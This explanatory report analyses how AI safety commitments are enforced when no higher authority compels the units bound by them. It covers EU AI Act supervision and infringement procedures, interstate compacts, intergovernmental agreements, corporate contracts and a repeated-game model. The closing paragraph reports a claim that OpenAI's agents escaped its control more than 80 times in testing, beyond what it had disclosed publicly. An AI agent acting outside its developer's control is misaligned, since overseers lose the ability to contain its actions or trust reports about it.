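| A hiring tool from an unrelated company | National authority | No AI regulator there to investigate or take complaints |
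| Facial recognition used by police | National authority | The same, although data protection authorities keep their own powers |
| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | None |

National authorities have considerable formal powers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can inspect a provider's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

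Each authority polices its own market, including products from companies based elsewhere in the EU. A company therefore cannot escape supervision across the EU by basing itself in a state that has not set up an authority. A strict authority can also affect other states' markets. Suppose Spain's authority orders a banned emotion-recognition product off the market and notifies the other states and the Commission, which then have 30 days to object. If none of them objects, the other authorities must restrict the product too. Otherwise, the Commission has 60 days to decide whether Spain's order was justified.

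The Commission cannot take over a case when a national authority is too lenient. It can overrule Spain for acting against a hiring tool, but if Spain does nothing, the Commission would have to sue Spain and show that the inaction breached EU law.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment postponed several deadlines. The new dates are from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), except those for the test environments, which are from CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

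| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments for AI developers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
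| Appointment of national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Member states that were late in setting up national supervision helped cause the postponement, which gave companies more time everywhere, including in states that had met their own deadline. In the second recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council blamed the extra burden on companies partly on these delays, alongside delays in writing technical standards.

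The Omnibus also centralised enforcement. The original act already let the AI Office monitor a system built by the same provider as its underlying model. The office now has exclusive competence over such systems, a change that took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It can inspect premises, accept binding commitments from a provider and impose fines. Because the rule extends to companies in the same group, a developer cannot put its chatbot under a national supervisor by having a sister company build it.

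This change limits the damage when a state has no national authority, because the AI Office now supervises the chatbots that leading developers build on their own models. National authorities are still needed to supervise the thousands of companies that build products on somebody else's model.

### What each state has to do

Article 70 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. Both authorities must be independent and impartial. The European Commission's *Recital 153* notes that a state can give the work to any kind of public body, so it can use an existing telecoms or data protection regulator.

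The authorities need enough money and permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Each state must report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate. It must also write penalty rules into national law. Without these rules, an authority that finds a breach might have no clear power to fine the company.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that a week before the August 2025 deadline, most states were behind schedule in naming their national authorities under the Act. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged the status of these authorities clear in nine states, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six, although all 27 had named the separate bodies that protect fundamental rights.

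The Commission confirmed newer figures in November, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026) in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, a Greek business newspaper. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had appointed no authority. Another ten states had made provisional choices that still needed formal approval, and the remaining eleven had finished their appointments. If this count is comparable with the earlier one, only two more states finished in the five months between them.

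Some of the remaining member states will take much longer. The Commission has criticised Estonia for its delay, but Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. The next parliamentary election is in March 2027. Pakosta blamed the delay partly on the EU changing its AI rules in the meantime.

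### Why the Commission has not sued

The Commission can open infringement proceedings, its legal procedure against a state that breaks EU law, as soon as a state misses a deadline. There is no clear evidence that it had done so over the AI authorities by early December 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, was still asking it to do so in November. He can't force it to act, because the Court of Justice has long let the Commission decide whether to sue a state.

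The Commission did pursue the same kind of failure under the EU's Deforestation Regulation. On 19 November it sent formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not appointing all the required authorities, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria had appointed authorities for every product except rubber. It had no AI authority, yet none of the three procedures it faced that month concerned the AI Act, as Podtepeto's *ЕК с три процедури срещу България през ноември* reports.

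Member states had to designate their deforestation authorities by 30 December 2023, and the Commission sent its letters almost three years after that deadline. At that pace, the first letters about AI authorities would go out in June 2028. The EU had repeatedly postponed the deforestation rules for companies, which may explain some of the wait. It has now also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the Commission could justify a similar delay on the same grounds.

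The Commission can move much faster. It wrote to all 27 states soon after they missed a May 2026 deadline to notify it of their laws implementing a directive on the energy performance of buildings, according to The Brussels Times' *EU crackdown intensifies as member states face legal action*. Checking whether a state has named an AI authority should be as easy as checking whether it has sent in those laws.

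There is a reasonable case for the Commission to talk to states before opening infringement procedures. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* gives the Commission's figures for the year to July 2026. It opened 874 infringement procedures, but also began 332 informal dialogues intended to avoid them, with a resolution rate of 74%. The Commission has said it is engaging with states on the AI Act to make timely implementation a priority, whereas it has brought cases over cybersecurity rules. But after fifteen months, six states have yet to make even a provisional choice. In 2025, 31 digital rights organisations argued that the Commission's lack of response was making governments hesitate, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*.

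### From a letter to a fine

If the Commission does sue, Articles 258 and 260 of the treaty set out the steps:

1. The Commission sends a letter of formal notice. The state usually has two months to reply.
2. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which explains the breach and sets another deadline, again usually two months.
3. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. The Court can declare that the state has broken EU law, and the state must then correct the breach.
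4. If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission sends one more written warning and can then return to the Court.
5. The Court can order the state to pay a lump sum, a daily penalty until it complies, or both.

Another state can also start a case under Article 259, after first taking the matter to the Commission, but states rarely sue each other.

The Court can normally fine a state only after a second judgment. It can impose a fine at the first judgment if the state has failed to notify the national laws that carry out a directive. The European Commission threatened Finland with such a fine in November 2026 over a directive on reporting rules (*Rikkomispäätökset*, 2026). This exception does not cover regulations such as the AI Act, so the normal rule would apply to a state that never appoints an AI authority, even though a regulation binds more directly than a directive.

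The procedure can take years despite its two-month deadlines, because the European Commission has no deadline for its own next step. The Commission wrote to Austria in July 2014 about public access to justice in environmental cases. It sent another letter in June 2021 and a reasoned opinion in November 2023, and in 2026 it still considered Austria in breach.

When the Commission asks for a penalty, it bases the amount on how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and how large the state is, as EU Reporter notes. Under its 2023 guidelines, the calculation is

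daily penalty = base rate × seriousness (1 to 20) × duration (1 to 3) × size of the state.

The base rate was €3,000, which the Commission adjusts for inflation. If a state with a size factor of 1 scored 4 for seriousness and 2 for duration, the Commission would propose €24,000 a day, or about €8.8 million a year. The Court can choose a different amount.

Suppose that state saves €5 million a year by having no AI authority. The penalty is higher than the saving, but it starts too late to deter much. If the first judgment comes after four years and the state then promptly appoints an authority, it has saved €20 million and pays no fine. A government that only wanted to save money would wait for the first judgment and then comply.

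### Poland's million euros a day

The Court can act before giving judgment if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm. It did so in 2021 in a case against Poland, over a law that exposed judges to discipline for questioning whether other judges had been properly appointed. The Commission sent Poland its first letter in April 2020 and went to court in April 2021. On 14 July 2021, the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend parts of the law and stop the work of a disciplinary chamber of its Supreme Court while the case continued. Poland did not comply, and on 27 October the vice-president imposed a penalty of €1 million a day.

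Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022, almost nine months later, but did not carry out other parts of the order. The Court halved the penalty in April 2023 to reflect partial compliance. The penalty stopped accruing on 5 June 2023, when the Court gave its final judgment against Poland. By then Poland owed more than €550 million. It had refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

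The penalty probably had some effect, but Poland had another reason to abolish the chamber. The EU was withholding about €35 billion in pandemic recovery money, far more than the penalty, until Poland reformed its system for disciplining judges.

The ordinary route took much longer in a dispute over Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers. The Commission sent its first letter in December 2015, and the Court ruled against Hungary in December 2020. Hungary did not comply, and in June 2024, eight and a half years after the first letter, the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day.

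The Commission could ask for an urgent order against a state whose breach of the AI Act was causing people immediate harm, such as scanning crowds with banned facial recognition. It would struggle to show that a state's lack of an AI authority was equally urgent.

### National courts and Francovich

People harmed by a state's breach do not have to wait for the Commission. In *Francovich* (1991), the Court of Justice held that they can claim compensation from the state in national courts. Italy had failed to carry out a directive that protected employees' wages when their employer became insolvent, and Andrea Francovich was one of the workers left unpaid. The Court later settled on three conditions:

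- the rule the state broke must be intended to give rights to individuals;
- the breach must be sufficiently serious;
- the breach must have directly caused the loss.

Francovich himself never received compensation under this rule, because the directive turned out not to cover his employer's type of insolvency.

Someone wrongly rejected for a job by an AI hiring tool might argue that a national authority would have stopped the tool. The first condition is a serious obstacle to that claim. In *Paul* (2004), German savers who lost money in a failed bank blamed poor supervision, but the Court held that the EU's banking directives did not give savers a right to have the authorities supervise banks in their interest. A court could treat the duty to appoint an AI authority in the same way. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority, which helps the claimant, but it does not guarantee a particular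 outcome. The claimant would also have to prove that an authority would have acted in time.

A claim is more promising when the state itself uses a banned system. If police used facial recognition illegally to identify and fine a protester, the protester could ask a court to cancel the fine and seek damages for breach of a ban meant to protect people in that position. A court that is unsure what the ban covers can ask the Court of Justice, and a national court of last resort normally has to. But this depends on the protester finding out what technology the police used, and on national courts being independent of the government.

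### Central or national enforcement

The case for central enforcement is strongest for general-purpose models. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so 27 separate investigations would mostly repeat each other and could reach different conclusions. Specialists are also scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If each state hired just five people to do similar work, they would need 135 in total.

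National enforcement is already fragmented. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* warns that having so many authorities, about 74 per state, could produce inconsistent rules. The total probably includes many existing product regulators that will seldom deal with AI. Pakosta thinks the EU should have a single oversight authority, and says that Estonia and Finland's prime minister are leading efforts on the issue. Estonia has an obvious interest in this, since it would no longer need to build its own authority.

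Defenders of national enforcement can argue that national regulators are closer to the people and organizations they oversee. A regulator in Lisbon can take a complaint in Portuguese, visit the hospital that uses the system and consult the officials who already inspect it. Portuguese courts can review its decisions, and Portugal's parliament can question its leaders. A small team in Brussels could not handle complaints and inspections for every employer, school and hospital in the EU. National authorities can still learn from each other through the AI Board. States compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices there on 18 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

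The Commission is not a neutral enforcer either. It both promotes and polices AI, and Mondaq's *Zooming In On AI* warns that the AI Office's dual role could affect its impartiality. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are based. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law. If the Commission gave in to such pressure, no national authority could take over its supervision of general-purpose models.

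So far, the Commission has been quicker to use its own powers than to make member states use theirs. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August 2026, four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

The current division of enforcement therefore makes sense for models and ordinary products. It is weakest when a state is the one breaking the act, because the police and the authority that supervises them belong to the same state. The act requires the authority to be independent, but a government that wants to use banned facial recognition has little reason to give it staff. The AI Office could be given power to investigate public bodies when a state has no working authority, although many governments would resist letting the Commission inspect their police.

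## When no higher authority can compel a subunit

A subunit can break a shared commitment when no higher authority can override, compel or punish it, but doing so may still leave it worse off. The other subunits can stop sharing test results, end a licence or drop their own restraint, so a subunit that expects to need the others' cooperation later has a reason to keep its promise.

How firmly a promise holds depends on whether it is legally binding, whether anyone can enforce it, and whether the subunit may leave. A promise is often strong in one of these respects and weak in another. For example, a treaty can legally bind a country even though no court can compel that country to comply. Similarly, a contract may let either side leave next year even if courts would readily enforce it until then.

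| Promise | Legally binding? | Who can enforce it? | May a party leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact between US states, approved by Congress | Yes, as a contract and as federal law | Another member state, in the Supreme Court | It depends on the text and the subject |
| Agreement between Canadian governments | Sometimes, but not on their legislatures | Courts, until a legislature changes the law | Yes, by legislation |
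| Agreement between Australian governments | Usually only politically | Courts, for definite obligations | Usually, at a political cost |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Yes, for parties that ratify it | No court | Yes, after about three months' notice |
| Joint venture contract | Yes | Either partner, in court or arbitration | As the contract provides |
| Seoul commitments | No | Nobody | Yes, at any time |

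### Compacts between American states

A compact is a contract between states. If Congress approves the compact, it also becomes federal law, and one member can sue another directly in the Supreme Court. So a higher authority can enforce a compact, even though the states wrote its rules.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015) shows how far that authority goes. In 1943 Kansas, Nebraska and Colorado agreed to divide the water of the Republican River, with roughly 49% going to Nebraska, 40% to Kansas and 11% to Colorado. Nebraska is upstream of the Kansas farms that depend on the river, so it can physically take more than its share. In 2005 and 2006 it exceeded its share by about 17%.

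Kansas lost $3.7 million as a result, which Nebraska agreed to pay. But water was worth much more on Nebraska's farms than on Kansas's, so Nebraska gained more than Kansas lost, probably several times more. If damages were the only remedy, Nebraska could take the water, compensate Kansas in full and still make a profit. The Court therefore ordered it to hand over another $1.8 million of its gains.

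Nebraska probably still profited from the breach after paying both sums. If it gained $15 million, about four times Kansas's loss, it kept $9.5 million. The award was too small to meet the deterrence condition for a single decision. The Court accepted a small award and refused Kansas an injunction because Nebraska had changed its laws after 2006 and had complied since.

Nebraska had broken the compact largely because it failed to control its subunits. Its legislature waited a year and a half after a 2002 settlement before amending the state's water law. The plans that followed aimed to cut groundwater pumping by only 5%, and the state left local boards to carry them out. Most board members were irrigators, who benefited from pumping. The boards faced no sanctions for missing the target and paid no share of the state's penalties. Nebraska fixed this by giving itself the power to force local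 cuts in dry years. A state that joined an AI safety compact and left the testing to developers, without making them pay for failures, would repeat Nebraska's mistake.

Nebraska could not have escaped by leaving the compact, but New Jersey was able to withdraw from a different one. In 1953, New York and New Jersey set up a joint commission to fight organised crime at their shared port. By 2018, more than 80% of the cargo passed through New Jersey's side, and New Jersey considered the commission outdated and bad for jobs. It passed a law to withdraw, and New York sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023) that New Jersey could leave.

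The compact did not mention withdrawal, so the Court applied the ordinary rule that either party may end a contract that requires continuing performance for an indefinite time. The rule does not extend to compacts that set boundaries, divide water or transfer property, so a state that gave up land under a compact cannot take it back by withdrawing.

An AI safety compact would probably resemble the port commission. If California and New York created a joint body to test frontier models and the compact did not mention exit, either state could leave once the body became inconvenient. The states can prevent this by writing exit terms into the compact. The Court cited several existing compacts that have such terms. One on radioactive waste lets a state withdraw alone, the Snake River Compact requires both legislatures and Congress to agree, and the Delaware River Basin Compact allows a state to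 end it alone only after 100 years. A century is far too long for AI rules, but requiring two years' notice, with the old duties continuing for any model already in training, would stop a state from leaving just before an unwelcome test.

The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are separate statutes with similar wording, not a compact. Each legislature can repeal its own law without asking the others, and the others would have no claim against it.

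### Agreements between governments in Canada and Australia

Canadian courts will hear disputes over agreements between governments, but an agreement cannot stop a legislature from changing the law. *The Spending Power* (Dunsmuir, 1991), a paper for Canada's Library of Parliament, describes the leading case. Under the Canada Assistance Plan, the federal government paid half of each province's eligible welfare costs. In 1990 it decided to limit the growth of its payments to the richer provinces (initially British Columbia, Alberta and Ontario) to 5% a year for two years.

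Suppose a province spent $100 million on welfare in one year and $120 million in the next. Ottawa would have paid $50 million and then $60 million under the old formula. Under the cap, the second payment would be $52.5 million, leaving the province $7.5 million short.

British Columbia argued that the federal government needed its consent. The federal government replied that the dispute was political and not for judges to decide. The Supreme Court of Canada decided the case anyway, but ruled against British Columbia because the formula was in a federal statute rather than in the agreement, and Parliament may amend its own statutes. The Court added that a province could at most expect to be consulted, and that even this expectation could not restrict the passing of laws. In this case the central government was the one that departed from the shared arrangement, and the provinces had no higher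 authority to appeal to except the courts.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018) applied the same principle to provincial legislatures. The federal government, five provinces and Yukon had agreed on a joint system of financial regulation, including a model law for each province to pass and a council of ministers to approve changes to it. Quebec's government, which had not joined, asked whether this improperly restricted provincial legislatures. The Court held that it did not, because an agreement between ministers cannot bind a legislature. An agreement that tried to would not be unconstitutional, but it would have no binding effect on the legislature. Ministers who sign an AI safety agreement can therefore promise to propose a law, but not that their legislature will pass it or keep it.

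Australia's High Court has been more reluctant to treat such agreements as law at all. *The Enigma of Justiciability* (Betts, 1964) analyses *South Australia v. Commonwealth* (1962). In 1949 the two governments agreed to convert railway lines to a standard gauge. The Commonwealth would provide the money, and South Australia would eventually bear three-tenths of the cost of converting its own lines. The agreement left the governments to settle the timing and order of the work later. They never fully did, and South Australia asked the High Court to declare the Commonwealth bound.

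South Australia lost. The chief justice saw a strong presumption that agreements between governments create only political obligations. Both parliaments had approved the agreement by statute, but this did not help South Australia's case. However, the judges accepted that a legal debt could arise once the governments had agreed on specific work and one had carried it out. Betts concluded that a government suing on such an agreement must show a definite obligation, and complained that the Court had not explained how definite it must be.

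If two Australian governments agreed to "cooperate on testing frontier models", they would probably have made only a political promise. But if one agreed to pay the other A$2 million for testing three named models by 30 June, and the other did the tests, a court would have a clear debt to enforce.

Governments can make an agreement much harder to escape by putting it in the constitution. According to *Constitutionalized Intergovernmental Agreements*, Canada has done this when creating provinces or changing the status of their public lands, and Australia has done it for its Financial Agreements on public debt. When New South Wales stopped paying interest on its debts in 1932, the federal parliament passed a law to seize the state's revenue, and the High Court upheld it. But constitutions are slow and difficult to amend, so they are a poor place for technical AI rules. A short duty to follow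 a jointly agreed safety law would suit them better.

### How Texas put the United States in breach

A state can also break a promise that its federation made to other countries. The federation is then responsible under international law, even if it has no legal means of making the state comply.

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty on consular relations by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could ask their consulate for help. The court held that the prisoners were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed, even if state rules barred their claims as too late. President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to carry out the ruling. Texas's highest criminal court refused to do so for José Medellín, who was on death row for murder.

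In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The majority agreed that the ruling created an international obligation for the United States. But American courts can apply a treaty as law only if Congress implements it by statute or the treaty itself shows that it should take effect directly. Neither had happened, and a presidential memorandum could not substitute for either. Congress could have required the reviews by statute, but it hadn't.

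Justice Stevens agreed that Texas had no legal duty to act, but thought that acting would help the nation's reputation, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report*. Texas executed Medellín that August. In January 2009 the International Court of Justice found that the execution had put the United States in breach of an order to prevent it, but Texas bore none of the legal responsibility. In 2004, Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of another prisoner covered by the ruling. Neither state was compelled to act, so the difference came from local politics and officials' views.

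Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the United States ratified a treaty promising people a way to challenge decisions that public bodies make with AI, and a state's welfare agency provided none. Without an implementing statute, the agency might put the country in breach of the treaty without breaking any American law.

The obvious precaution is to pass the statute before ratifying the treaty. This works well for duties on developers, but less well for duties on state officials, whom Congress generally cannot command. Negotiators who want the whole federation to comply therefore have reason to place treaty duties on companies where possible.

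### The federal clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention

Countries can avoid a repeat of *Medellin* by promising less. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Each party must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed on the first day, but it does not have to carry out the convention unless it ratifies it.

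Normally a country is responsible for everything its constituent states do, and cannot use its constitution as an excuse. But the convention's federal clause, Article 33, lets a federation choose to limit its obligations to fit the division of powers between its central government and its states. The convention must still apply to the central government. If a matter belongs to the states and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate on it, the central government must tell the states about the relevant provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage the states to act on them.

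Suppose a federation that has made this reservation leaves policing to its states, and one state's police use AI in a way the convention would forbid. The central government recommends a change and the state refuses. The federation has probably kept its promise, although people in that state have no more protection than before. Without the reservation, the federation would be in breach.

A federal clause therefore solves the central government's legal problem but not the safety problem. It is still useful because some federations might otherwise refuse to join, leaving even their central government's AI outside the convention. Other parties could ask the federation to report which states had acted on its recommendations, which would at least show where the gaps were.

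The EU has more power over its members. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contain the text of the convention, which the Commission proposed that the EU join as a party in its own right. The EU treaties make agreements the EU concludes binding on its member states, so the Commission could sue a government that ignored the parts within the EU's powers.

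The clause matters less for frontier models than for AI in public services, because the convention leaves out much frontier risk anyway. It excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to cover activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party can choose to apply the convention's detailed rules to private companies or to address the risks from their AI through other appropriate measures.

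### Joint ventures, minority stakes and departing teams

Companies face the same problem when they depend on a business they don't control. In a joint venture with two equal owners, neither can outvote the other. An investor that owns 30% of a laboratory can complain about a release but usually cannot stop it. When Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India against OpenAI's advice, OpenAI could have enforced only the rights in its contracts with Microsoft.

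A contract can give a minority owner a veto over specified decisions, such as releasing a model before an agreed test. It can also give the owner access to safety records and the right to seek a court order stopping such a release. The owner has to obtain these rights when it invests, since the laboratory has little reason to grant them later.

Damages are a weak remedy for a broken safety promise. They normally compensate the other party for its own loss. A joint venture partner may lose nothing when the venture skips a test, because the danger falls mostly on the public. The partners could set a large sum in the contract as damages, but American courts refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the loss the parties could reasonably expect.

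A safer approach is to make something valuable conditional on compliance. Suppose a cloud company owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies its chips. Under their contract, the cloud company could release each quarter's computing power only after an independent assessor confirms that the laboratory has completed the agreed tests. The cloud company would not have to prove a loss or wait for a judgment. The threat to withhold computing power works only while the laboratory has no other supplier and the cloud company is willing to lose the revenue.

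A spin-off is a business that a parent turns into an independent company. The parent has the most leverage just before the separation, when it still chooses the directors and owns the technology. It can license a model to the new company on condition that the company follows the parent's frontier AI framework, accepts audits, and imposes the same terms on anyone who receives the weights. If the company breaks those terms, it loses the licence and must delete its copies. The licence covers the parent's model and versions derived from it, but not a new model that the spin-off trains from scratch. The parent would need a separate promise covering future models, and investors might pay less for a company that had made one.

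Employees who leave are even harder to bind, because only the company made the safety commitment. California, where many leading laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining or founding a competitor. A laboratory can sue former staff for taking model weights, code or trade secrets, but not for using their general skill and experience.

A company can sign safety commitments after most of the people who could carry them out have left. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI, which signed the Seoul commitments two months later. Microsoft signed them too, but a team that left to start its own laboratory would have had no commitments until it made some.

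Some people leave a company because they want more emphasis on safety, which is partly why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. But others may leave to escape safety rules, and a company cannot prevent that by contract. Statutes cover these departures better than contracts do, because a new laboratory comes under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a frontier model, whatever its founders promised their old employer.

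### When cooperation sustains itself

Two subunits may keep a commitment without outside enforcement if they expect to deal with each other again. Game theorists model this as a repeated game. Suppose two laboratories choose in each period whether to comply or defect. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single period this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each laboratory does better by defecting. Over many periods, each can adopt the rule of complying until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a laboratory gives to the next period compared with this one. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.4 now.

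A laboratory that always complies gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it defects now and the other notices at once, it gets 5 in this period and 1 in every later period:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Now suppose the other laboratory needs two periods to notice. The defector gets 5 twice before retaliation begins, so its total is

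5 + 5δ + δ²/(1 − δ).

The same steps give 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², so δ² must be at least 0.5 and δ at least 0.71. If detection takes four periods, the threshold is about 0.84. Two laboratories with δ = 0.6 could therefore sustain the commitment with prompt detection but not with a delay of two periods.

The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. If a laboratory values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that both will still be competing on similar terms, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which barely passes the test with a two-period delay. If the chance of continuing falls to 60%, δ falls to 0.54 and the commitment fails.

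This is a serious problem for frontier AI because a laboratory that expects to gain a decisive lead soon has little reason to fear what its rivals will do afterwards. It may also gain more from defecting. If defecting alone yields 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even with immediate detection.

Another weakness of permanent retaliation is that a mistake can trigger it. If there is a 5% chance each quarter that one laboratory wrongly accuses the other, cooperation will last about five years on average. Temporary retaliation lets cooperation resume after a mistake, and it can be enough to deter defection. With δ = 0.8 and immediate detection, a defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in each period of retaliation. The present value of the loss is 1.6 for one period and 2.88 for two, so two periods deter it. If the other laboratory takes two periods to notice, retaliation has to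 last four periods.

Retaliating in kind would also be a bad policy, since a unit would be skipping safety tests because another unit had. Units of the same group can instead withhold test results, shared computing power or access to each other's models. In the model, any sanction that lowers the defector's payoff from 3 to about 1 deters defection as well as retaliation in kind does, and the public still benefits from the other units' safeguards. Independent rivals would have to check whether antitrust law allows such a boycott. They could also announce the breach, which would hurt the defector if customers cared enough to react.

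The calculation shows only that cooperation is possible. If each laboratory expects the other to defect, defecting is the best response in every period, whatever the value of δ. The laboratories still need some way to agree on the commitment and convince each other that they intend to keep it.

### How federations restrain opportunism

Federations have faced this problem for centuries. In *The Robust Federation* (2009), the political scientist Jenna Bednar distinguishes three forms of opportunism. A central government may take powers that belong to the states. A state may do less than its share of the common work. A state may also shift burdens onto its neighbours, for example by using weak rules to attract AI developers while the danger from their models spreads across the country.

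Bednar argues that retaliation between governments cannot hold a federation together alone. Governments often cannot tell whether a bad result came from cheating or bad luck, and harsh retaliation hurts everyone. They therefore overlook small breaches, which gives each government room to commit them. Four other safeguards help to limit these breaches: the structure of the central government, voters, political parties and courts. For example, a national party may discipline a state politician whose conduct threatens the party's prospects elsewhere.

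In Bednar's account, these safeguards work best together. Milder ones can respond to small breaches, leaving severe retaliation for serious ones, and one safeguard can catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each catch 40% of breaches, together they will catch about 78%. But if all three rely on the same developer's test reports, one misleading report could defeat them all, and the combined figure could be close to 40%.

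If an AI commitment has no strong central enforcer, its members should follow this advice and combine several modest checks that draw on different sources of information. Bednar's account fits companies less well, because they have no voters or political parties. It also concerns federations that can survive occasional breaches and adjust over decades, whereas an AI commitment may have to prevent the first serious breach and cover models that can change within months.

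Evidence from American rivers suggests how much states shift harm onto their neighbours in practice. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal government can authorise a state to issue and enforce pollution permits. A state with that power takes the political blame for restricting its own factories, while people downstream in other states get some of the benefit. In *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (2005), the economist Hilary Sigman tested whether this mattered.

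Sigman compared water quality at the same monitoring points over time, which removed the effect of permanent differences between rivers. Water quality was about 4% worse downstream of states with delegated enforcement, which Sigman attributed to free riding. The estimated cost to people downstream was $17 million a year. Other explanations remain possible, since states chose when to seek enforcement powers and other things may have changed at the same time.

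The result supports the worry that a state will enforce AI rules less strictly when outsiders bear most of the harm. The incentive may be stronger for AI, because people everywhere can use a model, while a river reaches only the states downstream. But a 4% decline suggests that most enforcement survived delegation. The federal government still set minimum standards and could take back a state's powers, so the study does not show what states would do without a higher authority. An average decline in water quality also cannot predict the risk of a rare AI disaster. Scientists can measure the pollution a river carries across a state border, but nobody has a comparable measure of the catastrophic risk that lax enforcement in one state imposes on the others.

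## Finding out whether a subunit has broken the commitment

To judge whether a subunit has kept a promise, an investigator first has to turn the promise into a test that specifies which unit must act, what event triggers the duty, what the unit must do, by when, and what evidence would show whether it did. A promise to "test our models for dangerous capabilities" specifies only the action, so almost any conduct is consistent with it.

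The first three promises in the table are duties under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and the fourth is an invented company policy.

| Promise | Unit | Trigger | Action | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Frontier developer | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish the report | No later than deployment | Dated report and release records |
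| Incident report | Frontier developer | Discovering a critical safety incident | Tell the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Messages showing when staff first knew |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Send a summary to the same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The assessment and the office's receipt |
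| Safety review | Product division | Planning a release | Complete the review | Before any outsider has access | Signed review and server logs |

Suppose the reviewers sign off on 20 March, but server logs show that an outside customer first used the model on 2 March. The division broke the policy by allowing outside use 18 days before sign-off, even if the review found nothing wrong.

If a commitment names only the company, the investigator should run the test separately for every subunit that trains, uses or sells a covered model. The investigator may find that the subunit complied, that it did not comply, that nothing triggered the duty, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence needs its own category, because treating it as compliance would reward subunits for keeping poor records.

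### Who controls the evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | What a unit could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | The developer | Tests it never ran, or poor results it left out |
| Incident report | The developer, which decides what counts as an incident | Events it calls minor, and the date it learned of them |
| Internal reporting line | Management, or the board if reports go straight there | Anything staff are afraid to report |
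| Whistleblower | The employee | Work the employee never saw |
| Independent audit | The auditor, within the access the company grants | Releases outside the scope of the audit |
| Subpoena or lawsuit | The attorney general and the court | Records that nobody kept |

A public authority can learn much more than a company publishes. California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out.

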